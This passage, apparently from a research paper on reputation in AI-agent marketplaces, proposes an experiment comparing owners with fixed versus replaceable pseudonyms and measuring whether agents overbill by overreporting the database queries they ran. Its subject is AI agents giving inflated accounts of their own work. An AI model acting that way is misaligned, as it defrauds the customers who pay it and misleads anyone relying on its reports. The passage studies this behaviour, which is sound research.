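The studies also do not follow owners from one name to the next. Researchers could do this with the method that exposed linked reviewers, by checking whether the wallet behind a badly rated agent soon funds a new agent. This would show how often owners discard names, but not whether being able to discard them makes their agents less truthful.

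A marketplace could run a direct test by randomly assigning half of its new owners a single permanent pseudonym and letting the rest replace theirs freely. Researchers posing as customers could then order jobs that require database queries and pay each agent for the number of queries it reports. If they ran the database themselves, they would know the true number and could compare overbilling in the two groups.
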